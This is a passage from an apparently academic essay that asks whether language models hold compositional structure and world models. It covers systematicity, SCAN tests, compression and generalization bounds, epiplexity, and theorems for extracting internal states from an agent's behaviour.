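In the 1980s many researchers began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach known as connectionism. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that such networks could not explain two features of thought. They called the ability to form an unlimited number of new thoughts productivity. Systematicity is the way abilities come in groups, so that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". As Russin and colleagues present it, the argument from systematicity is roughly this:

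1. People's abilities to understand such related sentences come together.
2. A system that combines separate symbols according to rules explains this, because it uses the same parts and the same way of combining them in both sentences.
3. In a network without such parts, each ability would be independent, so a network could have one without the other.
4. So the mind has recombinable parts, and networks without them are poor models of it.

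This argument is more secure than the one from productivity because it does not depend on infinity. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that a network that behaved systematically would merely be implementing a classical system, which stores symbols as separate items and manipulates them by rules.

David Chalmers answered that the argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a classical system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn object to features that all neural networks share, so if they were right, even such a network couldn't be systematic. Robert Hadley pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could easily write a classical program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

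Paul Smolensky tried to show how a network could represent structure without separate symbols. In his method, each word and each role in a sentence is a list of numbers, and the network binds a word to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (2, −1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Binding John to the lover's role gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Binding Mary to the other role gives (2, −2) and (−1, 1). The network adds the two grids and represents "John loves Mary" as

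(3, −1)
(1, 3)

None of these four numbers stands for John or Mary, but the network can compute who the lover is. It multiplies each row by the lover's role and adds up the products, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. Halving these gives (1, 2), which is John. The same procedure applied to "Mary loves John", whose rows are (3, 1) and (1, −3), gives (2, −1), which is Mary.

A system must also represent the role each word plays in a sentence. Millière and Buckner describe how older systems represented a sentence by averaging the numbers for its words, which made "a law book" the same as "a book law". Such a system reuses its parts but represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" identically.

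Smolensky's example shows that systematic behaviour doesn't require classical symbols stored as separate items. A follower of Fodor might still call his system an implementation of a classical one, since we can read the words and their roles off it. That dispute is about what counts as classical. For inferring structure from behaviour, it matters more that both designs have reusable parts and that we can't tell from the behaviour which design a system has.

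Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, because a network's activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from its activity for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", leaving no common property to trigger the same processing. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that the patterns in a language model need only be close together, as long as the model processes them in the same way. Researchers can test this by changing the model, much as Davies tests speakers by revision. Budding cites work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to rephrased questions also changed. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, its output described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model stored a separate entry for every wording, the edit would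 not have carried over like this, although Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

### Tests for compositional behaviour

Machine learning researchers now use tests very similar to Evans's. Russin and colleagues give the example of a learner taught the made-up instructions "dax", "flug" and "flug twice". If it has learned "twice" as a separate part, it should be able to follow "dax twice", for which a lookup table would have no entry. Philosophers and psychologists have long treated such generalizations as signs of compositional machinery inside the learner, and tests of this kind let researchers draw the same inference from experiments.

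In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a larger version called SCAN, with about 20,000 possible instructions. A network reads an instruction such as "walk left" and must produce the actions, in this case a left turn followed by a step. When the researchers split the instructions at random into training and test sets, standard networks made almost no mistakes on the test set. The researchers then removed every instruction with "jump" from the training set, except "jump" on its own. The networks still saw "walk twice", "look twice" and many longer combinations in training, but they got only about 1.2% of the new instructions with "jump" right. People do well on a modified version of the task.

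Success on the random split rules out a lookup table, because the test instructions were new. So a network can generalize to thousands of new inputs without treating verbs as interchangeable parts. It reuses something, but what it reuses may be tied to the particular verbs it has seen in combination.

These networks had learned only from SCAN, and their failure doesn't show that neural networks in general can't pass. Russin and colleagues report that a hybrid system, in which a network infers explicit rules from examples, solved the "jump" test almost perfectly. Networks without built-in symbols have also learned to generalize in this way after practice on many related tasks. Russin and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of text may have a similar effect. They think that behaviour can settle whether a network is systematic, but that finding out whether it implements a classical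 system requires looking inside. This seems right if the tests are varied enough, since a test with one new verb gives little evidence about how a network treats names or adjectives.

### When competence is only roughly systematic

Even human speakers are not fully systematic. They understand "kicked the bucket" to mean "died", which nobody could work out from the individual words. A model may handle most combinations correctly and fail on others for no obvious reason.

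Suppose a system can store only 10,000 axioms but understands 95% of the million sentences in the larger version of Evans's language. Each axiom must then help with at least 95 sentences on average, so the system reuses much of what it has stored, even though it misunderstands 50,000 sentences. We can learn more from which sentences it misunderstands than from how many. If they are exactly the sentences containing 50 particular names, the system probably treats names as parts and hasn't learned those 50. If they are scattered across all the names and predicates, it may have stored many common combinations as wholes, or grouped words by something other than their meaning.

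Someone who believes that the system has a fully general rule can attribute its mistakes to performance. But this could excuse any failure unless the mistakes depend on the demands of the task, becoming rarer when the system has more time or somewhere to write down intermediate steps. Failures on longer inputs could fit this pattern. The failures on SCAN don't, because "jump twice" is no longer than "walk twice", so those networks lacked a rule that applied to every verb.

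There may also be no sharp line between having a rule and lacking one. Millière and Buckner suggest that networks can generalize flexibly by blending the patterns they have learned, and that this may work better than strict rules in many situations. Such a model would become less reliable as combinations became less familiar. Its behaviour would still be good evidence that it uses states shared by many sentences rather than a table of whole sentences, but not that it has a single rule that treats all words alike.

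## What the mathematics of compression proves

A count of correct answers doesn't show how close a system came on the ones it got wrong. Information theory gives a finer measure by converting each prediction into a number of bits. We also measure the size of a network or a table in bits, so we can check whether a model saves more bits than it takes up.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose we want to write a text in zeros and ones so that someone else can recover it exactly. Each possible next word gets a codeword, and no codeword may be the beginning of another, so that the reader knows where each one ends. A codeword of n bits then uses up a share of 2^−n of the available strings, because no other codeword can start with it. These shares can add up to at most 1, as probabilities do, so choosing codeword lengths amounts to choosing probabilities. A probability of p corresponds to a length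 of log₂(1/p) bits. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length than one whose lengths match the true probabilities. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/4 after "The cat sat on the" and gives "aardvark" one chance in a million, encoding "mat" takes 2 bits and encoding "aardvark" takes about 20.

Since log₂(1/p) is rarely a whole number, giving each letter its own codeword wastes fractions of a bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the whole message as one number between 0 and 1. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the string AIXI and a model with a three-letter alphabet. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 at the start, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives A a probability of 0.2 and I a probability of 0.6. The first 20% of the interval therefore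 belongs to A and the next 60% to I, so the encoder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow this to the interval from 0.322 to 0.341, whose width, 0.019, is the probability of the whole string. Every binary fraction that begins 0.0101010 lies inside it, so the seven digits after the point are the code. At eight bits per letter, the string would take 32 bits. A receiver with the same model can divide the line in the same way and recover each letter by finding which interval contains the number. For a message of any length, the code is at most two bits longer than log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the whole message.

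The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its code length is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the tokens. Training a language model minimizes the average of log₂(1/p), called the loss. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token could therefore compress the text to 3 bits per token. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would need 14.97 bits per token.

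Any compressor can also be converted into a predictor, by giving a continuation a higher probability the less it lengthens the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common file compressor, to continue an article about the House of Lords, and it produced gibberish. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, continued the article in plausible English. Chinchilla is a far better predictor than gzip, but prediction and compression are equivalent for both, whatever the mechanism.

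### Counting the model

Delétang and colleagues tested models available in 2023 on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale images and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and fed pixels and sound samples to the models as if they were characters. The table lists compressed sizes as percentages of the original. The first four programs in the table could use the whole file at once.

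| | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
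| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained on web pages and books compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Its weights stayed the same, but its predictions improved as it processed more of each piece, so it was picking up patterns from the piece itself. This suggests that Chinchilla has some general way of continuing patterns. That method need not be sophisticated, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and simply predicting more of the same would save many bits. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

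The last column includes the weights, at two bytes each, because a receiver can't decode the file without the model. On this basis the small transformer does best and Chinchilla needs 140 times the space of the original text. Statisticians call this a two-part code. If the model H takes L(H) bits, the description length of the data x is

L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H)).

The principle of minimum description length recommends the model with the smallest total.

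Whether a large model saves more space than it takes up depends on how much data there is. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, so it can't save that much on 1 GB of text even if it predicts every word. If it saves one bit per token compared with a simpler method, it offsets its own size after 128 billion tokens. On 15 trillion tokens, it saves 1,875 GB, which is 117 times its size. If Llama 2's compression rate held up on longer texts, its 7-billion-weight version would compress better than gzip, even counting the weights, on texts longer than about 60 GB.

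Passages that occur only once can't produce such a saving, because storing them in the weights takes as much room as it saves in the text. They can account for at most 16 of the 1,875 GB, and the rest must come from things that recur. These may be shallow, such as a licence notice that appears on a million web pages, which a model can store once to save space on every page. gzip compresses text largely by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, and the stenographer in Queloz and Beckmann's example could do much the same with abbreviations. So a model that saves far more than its own size can't just be a store of its training text. It must reuse what it has stored, though some of the reused items may be memorized strings.

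With enough data, the two-part code can also separate an exact procedure from a heuristic. For a million random sums of two ten-digit numbers, writing out the answers takes 35 million bits, while the school method takes a few thousand bits and leaves nothing to correct. A network that ignored carries from more than three columns away would get about 3,000 of the sums wrong, and just listing which ones would take about 30,000 bits. But among 1,000 sums it would make only about three mistakes, which would take fewer than 30 bits to identify and not many more to correct. With so few sums, the heuristic would give the shorter description if it were 100 bits simpler than the full method.

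Another way to measure compressed size, the prequential code, doesn't require sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of text, using about 15 bits per token, and both train their networks on it. They repeat this for each following piece, which the sender encodes with the slightly better network. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the loss curve, plus the length of a short training program. Delétang and colleagues note that this method compresses better with large networks, but they didn't use it because both sides would have to repeat the whole training. Since the network encodes each piece before training on it, memorizing a piece helps only if it appears again. The total therefore measures how well the network predicts new text from the same source.

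Prequential codes can also give a rough estimate of how much information training puts into the weights. The estimate is the total code length minus the bits that the finished network would need to encode the same text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, calculated it for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, though the researchers can't explain why the loss curve has the shape that produces this result. For models of Pythia's size, rounding the weights to a few bits each and counting those bits gives a lower figure. The prequential estimate would become the lower of the two somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights.

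### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Switching from one programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is. The full table of ten-digit sums takes 3.5 × 10^21 bits, but a short program can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Most strings cannot be compressed this way, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

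No program can compute K(x) for every string x. We can prove that a string has a short description by producing one, but we can't always prove that it has none. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any given system of axioms has a limit such that it cannot prove any particular string's shortest description to be longer than that limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove that the weights of a trained network, which may fill terabytes, have no description a few pages long.

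In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short descriptions into a method of prediction. His predictor combines the forecasts of every predictor q that anyone could program, and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the length of its program in bits. The probability it assigns to a sequence x is

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every q

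log₂(1/S(x)) ≤ log₂(1/q(x)) + ℓ(q).

Solomonoff's predictor therefore needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than q to encode the whole sequence, however long it is. If a 1,000-bit program predicts every symbol with certainty, Solomonoff's predictor uses at most 1,000 bits in total. Each time it gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, it uses more than one bit, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times, even in a sequence of a trillion symbols.

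This is a strong mathematical link between compression and generalization, but it holds for an ideal predictor that no computer can run. The link applies to real networks only to the extent that training finds short descriptions. Even for the ideal predictor, accurate prediction doesn't imply reliance on one compact algorithm, because it combines the predictions of all programs, and many of them may fit the data.

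### Guarantees about new data

A weaker result applies to real networks. Suppose that a model has an average loss of R̂ on m independent training examples, and let R be its expected loss on new examples from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + Δ √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where C is the compressed size of the model in bits and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. The proof rests on how unlikely luck is. A model chosen in advance is unlikely to do much better on a random sample than it does in general. If we choose among many models after seeing the sample, one of them may have been lucky, but there are at most 2^C models with C bits. When C is small compared with m, there are too few candidates for luck to be a likely explanation.

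Suppose a network of 4,000 bits gets a million random training sums right. The formula guarantees, with 99% probability, that it gets at most 3.7% of new random sums wrong. For a table of the same million answers, which takes 35 million bits, the formula only guarantees an error rate below about 350%. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous because it is no better than what random guessing would achieve. The bound for the network is also loose, since 10,000 error-free test sums would support an error rate below 0.03%. It is interesting because it uses only the network's size and its performance in training.

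Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) proved the first useful bounds of this kind for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated whole documents as the independent examples, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, but allowed only a small set of numbers to vary and generated everything else from a random seed. This gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. On new text, the compressed model needed 10.53 bits per token, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same network trained in the ordinary way needed only 4.35, but was so large that its bound was 70.76, which is worse than random guessing. The useful bound therefore applied only to the much weaker model.

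Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got much better bounds by treating tokens instead of documents as the data points. With the weights rounded to two bits each, the bound was 4.28 bits per token for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and 6.39 for the version with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The larger model has a worse bound because of its size, even though it predicts text better.

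These bounds cover less than the earlier ones. They limit the average loss when the contexts in the data are kept and each next token is drawn again. If the data contain "The cat sat on the mat", the bound covers a new word after "The cat sat on the", but not a new sentence about a dog. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model can't do well just by repeating the one it saw. They also approximated the quantity they bound for GPT-2 models of several sizes, and found a correlation of about 98% with accuracy on other tasks. This makes the bound more informative in practice, but the argument from size depends on models answering new questions correctly, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

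A Markov chain is a lookup table that lists which tokens followed each short sequence in the training text, and how often. In the same paper, Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Markov chains and for GPT-2 models limited to equally few tokens of context.

| Previous tokens visible | GPT-2 bound (bits per token) | Markov chain bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
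| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |

The tables do slightly better when they need few entries. With four tokens of context, they become so large that their bound is vacuous, while the network's bound keeps improving. The researchers also trained networks on number sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers. When they rounded the weights more and more coarsely, the networks lost the random sequences much sooner than the formula-generated ones. We would expect both results if networks store regularities more compactly than a list would.

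In a 2025 paper, Finzi and colleagues tightened the bounds for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing. At three bits per weight, such a model has 0.15 bits of storage for each training token. In their worked example, the bound is about 5.5 bits per token, of which 2.9 are the training loss, while guessing would give a loss of nearly 16. They prove this only for single tokens in contexts from the training text, and leave open what it implies for whole passages or for the quality of a model's writing.

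All these formulas use only the loss, the size of the model and the amount of data. Two adding networks of the same size and accuracy get the same bound, even if one carries digits from column to column and the other works with remainders after division by primes. The guarantee also covers only average performance on examples from the same source, so a network can meet it and still get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. If the source produces numbers of at most ten digits, the guarantee doesn't apply to eleven-digit numbers. A good bound is therefore evidence that the network reuses some computation across examples instead of storing a lookup table, but it doesn't show what the internal states track.

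### Structure for an observer with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long a program takes to run. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game would be short, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. Its training program and the rules of the game are both short, and together they determine the finished network, so its weights have a short description too. Yet those weights fill megabytes and hold what the system has learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. A network that must choose a move quickly needs far more stored structure than the shortest description contains.

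A short description doesn't rule out a lookup table, since a short program can print the full table of ten-digit sums. The argument against the table is its size once unpacked.

To take account of time, Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that can produce samples of the data X, and calculate their probabilities, within T steps. Among these they choose the program P* with the smallest two-part code on average:

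P* = the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The epiplexity of the data is the length of P* in bits, and it measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use. The time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using P*, and it measures what looks random to that observer.

Pseudorandom generators show why the two need separate measures. Such a program stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is barely more than the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a fast observer, the string's time-bounded entropy nearly equals its length and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic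 in the length of the data. The evidence for much larger amounts in natural data comes from measurement rather than proof.

A quick estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This estimate isn't rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more careful method trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to transmit that text, given the second network's predictions. This method usually gives estimates several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

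In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step according to a rule about each cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes eight bits. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly mastered rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 their loss kept falling slowly as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules have equally short descriptions, so we can't infer from the length of a rule's description how much structure a network will acquire from data the rule produces.

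The order of the data also affects epiplexity. When a record of a chess game lists the moves first, the model can find the final position by applying them in turn. When the position comes first, the model has to work out which moves could have led to it. Finzi and colleagues found higher epiplexity for the second order, although both files contained the same games. They suggest that the harder task gives the model a deeper grasp of the board, but we can't tell from a number of bits whether the extra structure concerns the board. They also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on a version of epiplexity usable as a training signal, similarly finds that a representation can be easy to predict without being equally useful to another learner.

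The structure that suits an observer with limited time may also differ from the process that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and some patterns of cells move across the grid like objects. An observer with unlimited time could predict the grid by applying the rules to every cell. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with less time would do better to learn the kinds of objects and how they behave. Its states would then track objects that are not part of the rules.

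## Theorems that derive internal states from behaviour

For some tasks, we can prove which distinctions a system has to make. The system's size limits how much it can store, but doesn't determine those distinctions. The clearest result of this kind concerns machines that read a string of letters and answer yes or no.

### Histories that a machine must keep apart

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the Myhill–Nerode theorem in the late 1950s. Suppose a machine reads a's and b's one at a time, can't go back, and has to recognize strings in which the number of a's is divisible by three. The strings it may have read so far fall into three classes, by the remainder when we divide the number of a's by three. The table gives the correct answer for each class if the string ends there, if one more "a" follows, and if two more follow.

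| Remainder so far | String ends | Then "a" | Then "aa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |

No two rows are the same. If "a" and "aa" left the machine in the same internal state, reading one more "a" would lead to the same state in both cases, so the machine would give the same answer for "aa" and "aaa". One of those answers would be wrong. Every correct machine must therefore use different internal states for the three classes, whatever it is made of.

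Two histories x and y belong to the same class if, for every continuation z, the strings xz and yz have the same correct answer. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that a machine with finitely many states can do the task only if the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest correct machine has exactly one state per class. Some simple tasks have infinitely many classes. One is recognizing strings that consist of a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aaabbb". Each number of a's needs a different number of b's after it and so forms its own class, which means that no machine with a fixed number of states can do this task.

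The theorem gives a minimum number of states but no maximum. A machine that counts the a's in sixes is also correct, although it makes distinctions it doesn't need. So is a lookup table for all strings of up to 20 letters, arranged as a tree with 2,097,151 states, one for each string. Only a limit on size rules out this tree. A correct machine with two bits of memory has at most four states, so it can split at most one of the three classes in two, and each of the other classes has a single state. The closer the limit is to the number of classes, the fewer extra distinctions the machine can make.

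Even then, the theorem doesn't determine how the machine stores its states. A machine can store the three remainders as pairs of bits, voltages or positions of a dial. The theorem also assumes that the machine makes no mistakes. A machine that always answers "no" needs only one state, and it gives the right answer for about two-thirds of long random strings. Keyon Vafa and colleagues have nevertheless based tests for language models on the theorem.

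The machine can't go back to earlier input, and this matters for language models. Someone adding Levesque's twenty ten-digit numbers as she hears them has to keep track of the sum so far in some format. After ten numbers there are about 100 billion possible sums, so she needs at least 37 bits. If she had the list on paper, she could work column by column and never know the sum of the first ten numbers. A transformer is more like the person with the list, because it can draw on every earlier token in its context window.

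### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a much broader claim, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, a regulator responds to a system's state with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy, the average number of bits needed to report it.

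Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given state with the same action. A regulator that sometimes produced one outcome from a state and sometimes another could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever was more common overall. If two actions led to the same outcome, switching between them would add needless complexity. Conant and Ashby called the resulting rule, which assigns one action to each state, a model of the system.

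Suppose that the states and actions are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and that the outcome is the remainder when we divide their sum by three. The regulator can keep the outcome at 0 by answering 0 with 0, 1 with 2, and 2 with 1, so we can read the state off the action. But if the outcome is the product of the two numbers, the regulator can choose 0 every time. This is a fixed rule, so it counts as a model, even though the action carries no information about the state.

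Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *General agents contain world models* and deny that a fixed rule is meaningful evidence of a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo and his co-authors add that the original theorem covers only good regulators without needless complexity, as John Baez and John Wentworth had pointed out in blog posts. Virgo's team prove a version that holds for every good regulator, but it uses a different definition of a model and allows the model to be trivial. The slogan is therefore much stronger than what these theorems establish. We can infer a substantial model from good behaviour only if we assume that the behaviour is good in many different situations.

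### Causal models from robust decisions

A regulator that always chooses 0 fails once the outcome depends on the numbers differently. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that continue to do well when their environment changes. The paper describes the environment as a network of variables, where each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect these variables. An experimenter can change any variable, for instance by fixing its value, or choose at random between several changes. The agent knows which changes to expect but can't practise under them.

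Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always decides optimally, its decisions under all these changes determine the network. We can work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's payoff, including those the agent can't observe. The theorem applies only if the best decision depends on the environment, and there are exceptions for some finely tuned probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

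The proof uses the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose the agent bets on whether the grass will be wet, and the chance is 80%. The experimenter announces that he will dry the grass with probability q. The chance of wet grass becomes 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls to one half at q = 0.375, so an optimal agent switches its bet there. An observer who doesn't know the original chance p can calculate it from this switching point, since p × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5 gives p = 0.8. If the switching point moves when the experimenter also prevents rain, rain affects the grass.

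Weather records alone would not be enough to produce an agent that bets well under every intervention. Rain and wet grass would occur together in the records whether rain caused wet grass or wet grass caused rain, so without further assumptions the records fit both directions. The agent must have got the causal direction from something more than the records.

The full theorem requires an agent to make good decisions after every possible change to every relevant variable, and no test of a language model could cover all of those changes in a field like medicine. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions there, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. But a doctor who copes with one new ward might know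 only a few of these connections. Richens and Everitt expect that success under a smaller set of changes would reveal part of the causal model.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that stays the same over time. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

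A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal one.

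To extract the model, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.3. A robot has to push the door 100 times, returning to it after each push. Its first move commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. An optimal robot bets on "more than r" for every r up to 29 and on "at most r" from 30 onwards, because 30 is the median number of openings. We can find this switch by asking for the robot's first move at each value of r, without watching it push the door. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the probability. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

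A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but it can't be far off. Where the odds are very uneven, the wrong bet would cost it more success than δ allows. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
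| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.0065 | 0.0092 | 0.020 |

We can therefore learn as much about an environment from an agent that usually fails at long tasks as from a perfect agent limited to short ones. The probabilities of rare transitions are harder to recover. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, so the agent's policy need not distinguish the transition from an impossible one. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent whose goals concern only the next state gives no useful information about the transition probabilities.

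They also tried the method on agents that broke the assumptions, trained on random movements through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Yet the method worked in this small environment with agents that were competent only on average. The average error of the extracted model was low, and it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth that the agents could handle.

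The theorem locates information in the policy, the rule that connects goals and situations to actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Nor does it show that any component holds one. Their environment of 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts at each transition, the method needs about 100,000 either-or choices, which a table could store in 13 kilobytes at one bit each. Such a table, with a short list of routes between states, could pass the test. We could recover every probability from the places where its entries change, although no entry or group of entries is used to calculate anything.

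The theorem alone therefore doesn't support even the first of the four conclusions, that the system is not a lookup table. That conclusion depends on the argument from size, which applies only if the agent is competent at far more goals than the proof requires. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could list a response to all of them.

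Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal and still meet the requirement. His version also covers agents that can't see the state of the environment, even if all states look alike to them. After its first move, such an agent can do no better than wander at random until it passes through the right states, and it may achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. Only its first move depends on the transition probability. Cifuentes notes that the result no longer holds if the goals mention only things the agent can observe, because an agent may then be able to act optimally without knowing the underlying world. So the extracted model depends on what the goals refer to as well as on the agent's competence.

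In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a result about memory that resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem but allows for chance and mistakes. Suppose that an agent bets on whether something will happen, and that the chance is 80% after one history and 20% after another. If its memory is the same after both histories, it can't bet differently. Either bet will win only 20% of the time in one of the two cases, where the opposite bet would have won 80%. The agent therefore loses three-quarters of the attainable success in that case and none in the other, an average loss of 37.5%. Choosing the bet at random gives the same average. An agent with a much smaller average loss can't have the same memory for both histories in many pairs like this one.

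Nayebi also shows that if two agents have almost no loss and make no unnecessary distinctions, they must group histories the same way, though each may label the groups differently. This holds only for distinctions that the tests reward. For example, bets at even odds reveal whether an agent's memory separates likely events from unlikely ones, but not whether it separates a 60% chance from a 90% chance. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent compare each event with lotteries of known odds.

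### Belief states in trained transformers

We can also ask the Myhill–Nerode question about prediction, namely which pasts an optimal predictor must distinguish. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain the answer with a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next. Her belief state is the probabilities she should assign to the three possibilities, given the digits she has seen.

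| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To update her belief state, she multiplies each probability by the chance that the source would have produced the digit she saw, moves each possibility one step along the cycle, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1, and the random digit does so half the time. So if she sees a 1 at the start, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1, which is followed by a random digit, as to be the random digit itself.

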